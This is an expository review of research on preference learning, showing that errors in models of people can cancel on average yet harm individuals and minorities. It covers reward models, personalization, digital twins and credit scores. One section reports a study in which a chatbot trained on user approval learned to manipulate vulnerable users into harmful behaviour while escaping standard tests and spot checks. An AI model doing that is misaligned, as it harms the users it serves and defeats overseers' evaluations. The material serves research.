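One of the four car labels showed fuel costs calculated from the participant's own mileage and petrol price. This personalized label should help most when people's circumstances differ. Its estimated effect was larger for high-mileage drivers, but the difference was well within the margin of error, and its average effect was indistinguishable from that of the other labels.

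Allcott and colleagues say their exact estimates are unlikely to hold outside the experiments. Participants had only two options and saw the labels clearly, without the distractions of a shop. Some may also have reacted to the labels because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The researchers still expect variation to matter elsewhere, because a simple setting should, if anything, make people's reactions more alike. They don't offer a general rule for predicting which labels will increase the variation in mistakes.

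### Planning for an average person

In the detergent example, a planner who models one average shopper can still predict sales and tax revenue correctly, but will misestimate welfare. With Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's main estimates, giving every shopper a weight of 0.25 captures only about a third of the efficiency cost. A planner who compared drink labels by their average effect would also choose the graphic warning over the label that probably did more good.

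All these experiments measured people's own mistakes, but the same arithmetic applies when a machine makes the mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 detergent buyers leave their shopping to an assistant that accounts for the tax correctly but overestimates the detergent's value to half of them by 20 cents and underestimates it for the other half by 20 cents. The assistant will make the same purchases as the shoppers with weights of 0 and 2, at the same extra cost of $20.

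The size of the errors is harder to generalize from shoppers to AI assistants. Shoppers were more attentive to the tax when it tripled, but an assistant's estimate of a user's tastes may not improve when more money is at stake. Many of the shoppers' mistakes are also independent of each other, while a flaw in one assistant can affect all its users at once. And a shopper who sees the tax on a receipt can learn to allow for it next time, but a user may never find out that the assistant passed over something they would have liked.

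## Experiments on learned preference models and personalization

An assistant that shops for someone has to learn that person's tastes from past choices, so it needs a theory of how choices relate to tastes. The standard theory assumes that people's mistakes average out as the data grow. Researchers have tested what happens when they don't, and when a system is fitted to each user or group instead of to everyone's pooled choices.

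### Fitting a reward model to choices

A reward model gives each response a score, *u*. To learn the scores from comparisons, developers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring response *a* to response *b* is

P(*a* over *b*) = *e*^*u*(*a*) / (*e*^*u*(*a*) + *e*^*u*(*b*))

If the scores are equal, people choose each response half the time. They choose *a* 73% of the time if it scores one point higher and 95% of the time if it scores three points higher. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

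For sequences of actions, such as driving, the same assumption is called Boltzmann rationality. Under it, a person takes each action with a probability proportional to *e*^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the action's long-run value to that person and β is how reliably the person picks good actions. The person chooses at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best action when β is very large.

This assumption builds the cancellation defence into the software. If someone picks the worse of two responses 27% of the time, the scores still converge on the right values given enough comparisons, because the formula accounts for that many mistakes. But the formula also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last one.

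Suppose a nearby café is worth 3 to an impatient person and a more distant one is worth 5, but the person always goes to the nearby one. An assistant starts with even odds on whether the distant café or the nearby one is better by 2. With β at 1, each visit to the nearby café multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong answer by *e*², or about 7.4. After five visits, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. An assistant that had ignored the visits would still think the odds were even.

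### People with systematic biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated many such biases. They started with the standard equation for making the best long-run choice and changed one part at a time to produce simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic or overconfident about controlling chance events. A program then estimated what each of them wanted. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality, its estimates could be worse than its initial guess.

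More encouragingly, the program often did much better when it was given the right type of bias, even if the strength was wrong. Biased people could also reveal more about their preferences than perfectly rational ones. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, far-sighted drivers all merged in much the same way, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about what they wanted. Short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed and merged if they didn't, which narrowed the four possibilities to about two.

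In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a human model can be almost perfect and still lead to an enormous error about what someone wants. In a version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter, θ, determines whether high or low numbers are better for that person. A choice near 1 would normally suggest that θ is near 1. But suppose people with a θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model assumes to pick from one tiny range near 1. If the range is narrow enough, this affects only about one choice in 10,000. Yet if the only recorded choice falls in that range, a program using the model will infer a θ near 1 when the choice actually points to a value near 0.

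This requires a bias in exactly the place where the data happen to fall, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They also proved a more reassuring result about the average over all the datasets that a person might produce:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

Here *c* measures how sharply the person's behaviour points to one set of wants. The result requires behaviour to be log-concave, which roughly means that once a rising reward starts to make an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this plausible-sounding condition fails.

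The guarantee can also be very loose. For someone who misjudges how the world responds to their actions, the divergence is at most the size of the misjudgement times 2*AR*/(1 − γ)², where *A* is the number of actions, *R* is the largest reward and γ is the weight on future rewards. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and a γ of 0.99, the bound is 100,000 times the size of the misjudgement.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. Hong and colleagues simulated people who overestimated their control over chance events, cared too little about the future, misjudged a spacecraft's engines in the game Lunar Lander or were still learning to play. In every case, a small error in the human model led to only a small error in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten real players, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The inferred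 reward became steadily more accurate as the model came closer to the players' behaviour.

These errors had little effect because they were small, not because they cancelled. The program also had to infer only one number in each task, such as the landing pad's position. The researchers merged the ten players' games into a single average player, so the results can't show whether the inference would have worked for each player.

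### When mirror-image mistakes cancel

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of error using simulated people who crossed grids containing lava. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than if it had known which options the person considered, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

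They found a case in which losses cancel. Suppose one person considered three routes but their robot assumes five, while another considered five but their robot assumes three. If both people choose the same route, each robot forms the belief that the other should have had, so one robot's regret equals the other's gain. When the two mistakes are equally common, expected regret is zero. In the simulations, robots that assumed too few options had an average regret of 0.04, and those that assumed too many had an average of −0.04.

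Even here, one person loses what the other gains, and the standard deviation of regret was about 12 times as large as either average. The errors also cancel only if the person considered the best option. When only the robot had considered the best option, and the person had considered some options that the robot hadn't, average regret was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. In such cases, the person may choose the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot then infers the opposite of their actual preferences.

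Median regret was zero for every type of mistake, so a developer who looked at a typical case would have seen nothing wrong. There were only 24 runs of each type, and the 2.06 figure depends heavily on a few runs with very high regret.

### Hidden context

Pooling many people's choices creates another problem, even if nobody makes mistakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is answering. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students.

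Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from an answer that mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20 units. The average gain from mentioning it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it ln 4, or about 1.4 points, below the alternative. The scores would be the same if all users disliked reading about the grant and pressed the wrong button 20% of the time. The low-income students' choices therefore have the same effect on the scores as mistakes, and a chatbot trained on those scores stops mentioning the grant.

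Neither more comparisons nor a better algorithm would solve this. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average benefit would be −0.4, so leaving out the grant would be better on average, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

With more than two responses, the fitted scores rank them by Borda count, which here is the average probability that a response beats each of the others. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that if 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, a model trained on their pooled judgments will favour directness. That is true if annotators compare only those two styles, but when they also compare others, the Borda count can rank caveats above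 directness.

Now suppose they compare a direct answer, a response with one caveat and a response with many caveats. The 60% rank them in that order. The 40% rank the response with one caveat first, the one with many caveats second and the direct answer last.

| Response | Beats the direct answer | Beats one caveat | Beats many caveats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
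| One caveat | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Many caveats | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The answer with one caveat wins, although most people prefer the direct answer. If the developer removes the answer with many caveats, the direct one wins. Which group gets its favourite answer can therefore depend on which other responses the developer included. Annotators can also change the result by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer many caveats to one, the direct answer would also win.

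Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, except with some unusual distributions, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when the hidden variation is independent for each response and has the same distribution for all of them. Variation from passing moods might meet this condition. It isn't met by people's reactions to the Pell Grant, which vary far more than reactions to other advice.

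### Scores with a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In the simplest version, each response has an average score μ and a spread σ, and

P(*a* over *b*) = Φ((μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)) / √(σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)²))

A wide range of scores is a warning sign that people disagree about a response or are judging it by different standards. The developer can also make the system cautious by ranking responses on a score near the bottom of each range.

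The researchers tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and the other half recorded which was less harmful. The reward model's input didn't include which question the annotators had answered. The researchers then checked how often the model scored the harmful response higher when the prompt was a jailbreak, which is designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

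| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single scores | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, ranges | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, ranges with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

All of the improvement came from the caution, since the ranges alone made jailbreaks more successful. The caution also lowered accuracy on ordinary requests by 2 percentage points. The cautious version used the bottom 1% of each range, so a response that slightly more than 1% of people hate would score badly. That is sensible for dangerous answers, but on matters of taste it could let a small group overrule everyone else. The hidden context in this test was also a difference in instructions rather than between people, and every user would still get the same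 chatbot.

### Personal data that make predictions worse

A developer can deal with hidden context more directly by giving the model the missing information. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, studied medical models that use attributes such as age and sex. They argue that any group that provides such information should get more accurate predictions in return. To check this, a developer trains a second model without the attributes and compares the two models' error rates for each group.

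In the simplest example, a program predicts whether each of 101 people has a condition. Without data on age and sex, its best policy is to predict that nobody has it.

| Group | With the condition | Without it | Mistakes by the generic model | Mistakes by the personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
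| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

The personalized model can add points for being young and for being a woman, but it can't treat young women as a special case. To identify the young men and the older women, it has to add enough points for either attribute alone to cross the threshold. Young women get both sets of points, so the model is wrong about all of them. Total mistakes fall by more than half, but all the remaining mistakes are about young women, for whom there were previously none.

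The same thing happened on a smaller scale with real data on 1,152 people screened for sleep apnea. Adding age and sex lowered the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. But it raised the rate from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested models on unseen patients from six clinical datasets. With a standard logistic regression, adding the attributes significantly raised the error rate of at least one group in four of the datasets and lowered the average error rate in only one.

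Training a separate model for each group lowered the average error rate in five of the six datasets, but results varied widely between groups. In a dataset grouped by age and HIV status, one group's error rate rose by 23 percentage points, presumably because its model had few patients to learn from. But in a study of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, the error rate for black women was 59% with the generic model and only 26% with a separate one.

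The researchers propose giving each group whichever available model serves it best. This is a simple and sensible fix, but the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. If a developer picks the best of three models and measures its advantage on the same patients, the chance errors that helped that model get picked also tend to inflate its measured advantage, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

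### Harms too small to test

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, extended this comparison to predictions of quantities, such as the length of a hospital stay, and to explanations of predictions. They proved that a personalized model can be exactly as accurate as a generic one for every group while its explanations become clearer for some groups and less clear for others. For example, adding a white blood cell count to a model that already detects pneumonia perfectly from X-rays can't improve its accuracy, but its explanation might then attribute the prediction partly to the count, although the X-ray was enough.

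In one case study, a model predicted whether intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. Adding age and race improved its average accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. Multiplying each group's change in accuracy by the group's size gives the number of patients affected.

| Group | Patients | Change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | −53 |
| White, 18–45 | 1,146 | −5 |
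| Nonwhite, over 45 | 3,052 | +8 |
| Nonwhite, 18–45 | 696 | +15 |
| Total | 13,337 | −35 |

The model made 58 fewer mistakes about white patients and 23 more about nonwhite ones. When the same data were used to predict the exact length of stay, accuracy improved for every group.

However, these differences may be due to chance. Cornelis and colleagues derive a minimum group size below which no statistical test can reliably tell whether personalization helps every group. For yes-or-no predictions with equal groups, it is

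ln(1 + 4*d*(1 − 2*v*)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

where *d* is the number of groups, *v* is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict and ε is the smallest improvement worth detecting. With four groups, a 25% chance of error and an improvement of 0.2 percentage points, each group would need about 400,000 patients. Even for a 2-point improvement, each would need about 4,000.

The formula describes the hardest case for a test, and some real datasets will be easier. But it shows that a promise to leave no group worse off may be impossible to check for the smallest groups. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups.

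### Personalized chatbots

Chatbots can use a user's past conversations to personalize their answers in much greater detail. Gârbacea argues that this can help users with minority preferences without making answers worse for the majority, and cites average gains of 15–30% on a standard benchmark. Experiments that measure more than the average have less favourable results.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested each step of personalization with real conversations. In the first step, the model extracts facts about the user. When annotators were unsure about an extracted fact, the most common reason was that the model had overgeneralized, such as by inferring that someone "is learning French" from one translation request. A mistake like this persists once the system stores it.

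The next step is to decide which facts matter for a new request. Each human annotator considered about 20% of the facts relevant, whereas the language models chose 40–60%. The models also agreed with one another more than with people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people and 0.30 between a model and a person. Averaging the judgments of several models would therefore leave most of the error in place, because the models share it.

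In the final step, annotators compared personalized answers with generic ones and rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better, although the models had used only facts that people considered relevant. Language models acting as judges gave the same answers higher ratings than people did. Some of these models gave higher ratings to answers merely for mentioning a fact about the user, which had little effect on people's ratings. The human ratings came from three annotators, not from the users themselves, who might have liked the answers more or less.

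*PrefDisco* (2025) reports a similar problem in tests of 21 models on ten tasks with simulated users. In 29% of cases, simple attempts at personalization suited the user worse than a generic response. Generic responses didn't serve individual users well either, so the result doesn't support giving everyone the same answer.

Personalized reward models don't remove the disadvantage of having unusual tastes. *PAFO* (2026) tested three such models on two datasets and found that all of them were less accurate for users with rarer preferences, as Haupt's theory of recommenders would predict. The paper's own training method raised accuracy for minority users and preserved it for the majority.

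### Training on users' approval

Harm to some users can even raise average approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use. Some users, who were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged what they already wanted to do, while the rest rewarded good advice.

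Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The errors don't cancel in this case, because the ratings record the harm to vulnerable users as a benefit, so a developer would see satisfaction rise across the whole population.

Checking a sample of conversations might not reveal the problem. If only 2% of users get harmful answers, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those answers. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led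 to subtler manipulation.

The experiment shows that a system can learn to treat a small group badly without anyone intending it, as long as the group is recognizable and its approval is easy to win. The users and their ratings were simulated, so the results don't show how common this is among real people.

### The case for pooling

The evidence against pooled models doesn't mean that each user should have an entirely separate one, because estimates based on one person's data are very noisy at first. Suppose the levels of detail that users want average 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and each rating a user gives has a random error with a standard deviation of 3. An assistant can use the common level of 5, rely only on the user's own ratings, or blend the two using the standard Bayesian weights. The table gives the expected squared error for each approach.

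| Ratings from the user | Common level | Own ratings only | Blend | Own ratings only, user who wants 8 | Blend, user who wants 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.66 |

A purely individual estimate needs nine ratings to do as well on average as the common level. The blend is best on average however much data a user provides, but after nine ratings, the user who wants 8 would be better off with the purely individual estimate. The assistant can't make an exception for such users because it doesn't know who they are, and many users whose ratings average 8 really want something closer to 5.

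A general-purpose model doesn't necessarily solve the problem of limited data. In an experiment from *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a small language model read a description of a user and chose between pairs of texts. It picked the one that better matched the user's reference text 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. When a reward model trained for individual users chose the best of 30 texts, the match was 15.5% better than with a random pick. Larger models might do better at the pairwise task, but the result shows a description of the user isn't enough by itself.

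*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) recommends measuring accuracy for each user as well as on average, and tests methods on new users who have supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. It also checks for a "personalization tax", meaning a loss of general ability or safety as the model adapts to a user.

### What the remedies guarantee

Each remedy protects different people:

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost | Who can still lose |
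|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min training | The worst-served known group does as well as the model allows | Higher average loss | People unlike the rest of their group |
| User-specific reward models | Nothing for a particular user | Data from every user | New users and those with rare tastes |
| No-group-worse-off test | No tested group does worse on average than with the generic model | Large samples from each group | Untested groups, and individuals within tested ones |
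| Asking the user | Random errors in the answers average out for that user | The user's time | People whose answers are consistently misleading |

Max-min training, a form of group-robust training, minimizes the loss of whichever group fares worst. In the earlier example where 900 users want a detail level of 5 and 100 want 8, it would move the common level from 5.3 to 6.5, where every user's loss would be 2.25. This would greatly reduce the minority's loss but raise the average loss from 0.81. A group whose wishes are hard to predict could also dominate the training without benefiting much from it.

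The method in *PAFO* is meant to improve answers for the minority without making them worse for the majority. In the example, no single level for all users can do this, because any move from 5.3 towards 8 makes answers worse for the 900. It is possible only if the system can tell the two kinds of user apart at least some of the time.

A no-group-worse-off test is easier to add to an existing system, since it needs only one extra model to fall back on. But it compares group averages, so gains and losses within a group still cancel, as they do with Kallus's lower bound.

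Of these remedies, only asking the user makes errors cancel within one person's own experience. *T-POP* (2025) does this by showing a new user pairs of responses during normal use and adjusting the chatbot's output based on their choices. It reports significant gains after few interactions. If each answer has a 73% chance of revealing which of two styles a user prefers, and the mistakes are independent, the majority of five answers will be right about 88% of the time. This may allow the system to follow the choices of a user with minority tastes instead of treating them as noise.

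It works less well when a user keeps making the same mistake. The impatient café customer would give the same misleading answer to all five questions. The vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' simulation were already telling the chatbot exactly what they liked.

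## Tests of simulated people against the real individuals

To save people's time, some companies now ask a language model what those people want. They give the model one person's earlier answers and have it predict how that person would answer new questions. Researchers call such a model a digital twin. They can use twins to test directly whether errors cancel on average but not for individuals, by asking the real people the same questions and comparing the twins' predictions with both the population's average and each person's answers.

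### The human ceiling

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 Americans for almost two and a half hours each, over four sessions. They built a twin of each person from most of the answers and tested it on the rest, which came from 16 classic psychology experiments and a survey about buying products. The score for each answer is

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

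If a person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the twin scores 0.833. On a yes-or-no question, it scores 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.

The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, the participants answered the test questions again at least two weeks later. Their second answers predicted their first with 81.7% accuracy, and the twins reached 87.7% of this human ceiling.

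That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing also scores well above zero. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss would score 50%, which is already 61% of the ceiling. A twin could also score above the ceiling. Someone who would say yes four times out of five gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time, but a twin that always says yes matches that person 80% of the time. The journal version, *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), suggests treating its results as a lower bound, since others may find better ways to build twins.

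### Nineteen new studies

The original test used well-known experiments, which the language model may have read about in training. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part in all. Each twin, based on GPT-4.1, received about 128,000 characters of its person's earlier answers. The researchers also tested the same model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no personal information.

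| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing personal | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, the full twins would miss by an average of 1.51 points, and the demographic versions by 1.52. Chance could easily explain a difference this small. The earlier answers did help with the correlation, which measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins that do the same. But 0.197 is still low. It means that the twins account for about 4% of the variation between people. (The model with no personal information scored above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

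The averages weren't reliable either. For a typical outcome, the twins' mean was 0.35 standard deviations away from the human mean, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from averaging only about ten people's answers. Most of the twins were too trusting of other people, too comfortable with hiring algorithms and too well informed. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a more extreme error that averaging over more twins would not correct. In a standard scenario about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but with five other language models only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did.

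### How accuracy can be high when correlation is low

Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with full information might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, so the two methods are equally accurate, but only the twins with full information rank the two people correctly.

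The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose 1,000 people use the same scale, and 250 answer 3, 500 answer 4 and 250 answer 5.

| What the twins answer | Their average | Average miss | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for everyone | 4 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0 |
| The right mix of answers, dealt out at random | 4 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Each person's own answer plus one | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |

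The method with the most accurate totals uses no information about any individual. It assigns answers at random in the right proportions, which reproduces the whole distribution, so a pollster who compared the simulated totals with the real ones would find nothing wrong. The only method that distinguishes between people has the least accurate totals, because each of its answers is one point too high. Subtracting a point from every answer would make it perfect.

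### A pull towards the typical person

Actual digital twins are closest to the method that answers 4 for everyone. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a 0–1 scale, the full twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they simulated, but by only 0.175 from those of the model with no personal information and 0.132 from those of the demographic versions.

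Compressing answers can make predictions more accurate. When the correlation is 0.2, predictions have the smallest squared error if their standard deviation is a fifth of that of people's answers. If people's answers have a variance of 1, the mean squared error is then 0.96, compared with 1 if everyone is predicted to give the average answer and 1.6 if the predictions vary as much as people do. Aigner and Cain's employer moved noisy test scores towards the average for the same reason. Simply spreading out the answers to make the simulated population more lifelike therefore makes the predictions for individuals worse. When Zhang and Ma adjusted twins' answers to match the human distribution, the correlations for individual questions fell.

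The compression produces the largest errors for people whose answers are furthest from the average, as in Castro and colleagues' model of an AI with too narrow a prior. If people's answers average 4 and each twin's answer is only a quarter as far from 4 as its person's, someone who would answer 6 has a twin that answers 4.5, and someone who would answer 2 has a twin that answers 3.5. When these two kinds of people are equally common, the errors cancel and the mean is exactly right, but each person's twin is still 1.5 points too close to the average.

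In all 17 of Toubia and colleagues' test tasks, Zhang and Ma found that the twins' answers tended to be too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. Some of this comes from noise in the human answers, since people with extreme answers would also tend to answer less extremely a second time. The pattern alone isn't enough to tell how much of the error comes from the model.

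A small average error doesn't rule the pattern out. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a simulator of small merchants that the company Semilattice built from public writing. Its errors averaged +0.44 scale positions, with a typical standard deviation of 1.85, so bias contributed only about 5% of the mean squared error. But the test included each question with a non-neutral answer twice, once worded positively and once negatively. A pull towards the middle of the scale would make the answer too low in one version and too high in the other, so these errors would largely cancel in the average.

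Simulated answers can also be pulled towards the model's default profile of a typical person, and then the errors may not balance even across the population. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 the Facebook posts of 125 users and had it fill in a personality questionnaire as each of them. For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, the average error was 0.50. It was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Two smaller models given no posts had an average error of 0.47. These were all older models, but the example shows that an average error reveals little about whether a model has learned anything from a person's writing.

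Checking accuracy by demographic group may not reveal which people are simulated poorly. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built twins of people in a long-running Dutch survey and found little difference in accuracy by gender, age or type of household, but much lower accuracy for people with rare patterns of answers. This is partly inevitable, since a model that favours common answers must be least accurate for people who rarely give them. Peng and colleagues did find differences between demographic and political groups. Their twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views.

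### Estimating an average or acting for one person

To estimate an experiment's average effect, a researcher doesn't need to know who gave which answer. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested how far this helps, using 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. One tested whether people choose differently when the same options are worded as gains or as losses. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their digital twins' answers by 0.94, which is reasonably close. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003, so a person's own twin predicted their answer essentially no better than another twin from the same group would have.

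This experiment was also famous, and a twin can reproduce a famous result by recalling it. In Peng and colleagues' new studies, twins showed a strong effect in a classic experiment on default options but not in a new one.

A cautious researcher could use both kinds of data. The method is to take the twins' average over many people, then correct it by the average gap between twins and humans among those who really answered. The correction removes the twins' bias, however large, but the result is more precise than the human answers alone only if the twins can tell people apart. If ρ is the correlation within each experimental group, then even an unlimited supply of twins reduces the variance of the estimate by at most about ρ². Suppose a study planned for *N* participants and recruited only *n*. Twins can make up the shortfall only if

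ρ² > 1 − *n*/*N*

For a study that is 10% short of participants, ρ must be above 0.316. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26, so the twins couldn't replace even the missing tenth. The experiment with the highest correlation also had a simulated effect in the wrong direction, which shows that accuracy about individuals and accuracy about the average effect don't guarantee each other.

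Zhang and Ma distinguish two kinds of correlation between the answers of twins and those of the real people. Correlations across people on a single question were mostly below 0.3 and often no better than chance. Correlations across questions for a single person were medium to large, but these are much easier to achieve. If nearly everyone agrees with one statement and rejects another, a twin can reproduce most of a person's pattern of answers without knowing anything about that person. A vendor who reports a high correlation should say which kind it is.

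Twins are therefore most useful for work such as drafting a survey, where a researcher wants to know which questions almost everybody will answer the same way. In the Dutch study, adding personal information cut the distance between the simulated and human distributions from 0.53 to 0.30, on a measure where 0 means identical, but raised the share of exact matches for individuals only from 48% to 54%. A company could perhaps use twins to rank customers by their likely interest in a product, if it can tolerate many mistakes. An assistant that negotiates or buys for one person needs that person's actual answer, and Peng and colleagues' evidence indicates that a twin predicts it hardly better than a model given no information about the person.

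### Newer models and easier questions

Newer models have improved the averages more than the predictions for individuals. Wang and colleagues also simulated a survey of how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. Moving from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4 roughly halved the distance between the simulated and human results, from 44.8 to 23.3 points, but raised the correlation for individuals only from 0.19 to 0.22. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1, with a correlation of 0.232 after they turned its randomness off. On the original Twin-2K-500 test, the six models Zhang and Ma tested scored between 67.8% and 72.0%, so the best of them only matched the earlier twins. The newer DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 experimental effects, compared with 5 to 7 for the others, but it was not the most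 accurate about individuals.

Stronger models were available by late 2026 and may do better, but some of the limit seems to come from the data. Peng and colleagues gave a conventional machine-learning model the same background information as the twins and also trained it on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, which the twins did not have. Its correlation still stayed below 0.29.

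Results are much better when the new questions are closer to the information the model already has. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a German household survey, using three models small enough to run on a single chip. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59. For one model, personal information raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the American studies. The researchers held out test questions at random from the same survey. About two-thirds of these concerned migration, housing, work or income, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. A model given a person's job, household and country of birth can work out many of the other facts on such a form, which is easier than predicting what the person will think of something new.

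## Credit scores and other systems in use

Digital twins do best when a new question is close to information the model already has, and lenders face a similar limit. Credit scores predict whether people will repay a loan rather than what they want, so they aren't human models in the strict sense. But lenders eventually learn which borrowers defaulted, so researchers can measure the scores' errors far more reliably than an assistant's errors about what its users want.

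### Noisier scores for minority and low-income borrowers

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined the credit reports of 50 million Americans with property records, data on lenders and a marketing database. They used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and counted people in the bottom quarter of the income distribution as low-income.

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Studying only approved borrowers would leave out many of the people a noisy score might have misjudged. Blattner and Nelson therefore used other debts, counting any applicant, approved or rejected, as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. Among approved applicants, this measure was closely related to default on the mortgage.

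One measure of a credit score's accuracy is the chance that it ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. Guessing would achieve 0.5. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, achieved 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It achieved 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants. Its advantage over guessing was therefore about 16% smaller for minority applicants and 22% smaller for low-income applicants.

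Poor model fit could have caused the gap. US law forbids lenders to use race in a credit score, so one formula for everybody might miss patterns specific to a minority. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on data from about 365,000 applicants. Fitting a separate model to each group, or giving the groups equal weight in the training data, hardly changed the gap.

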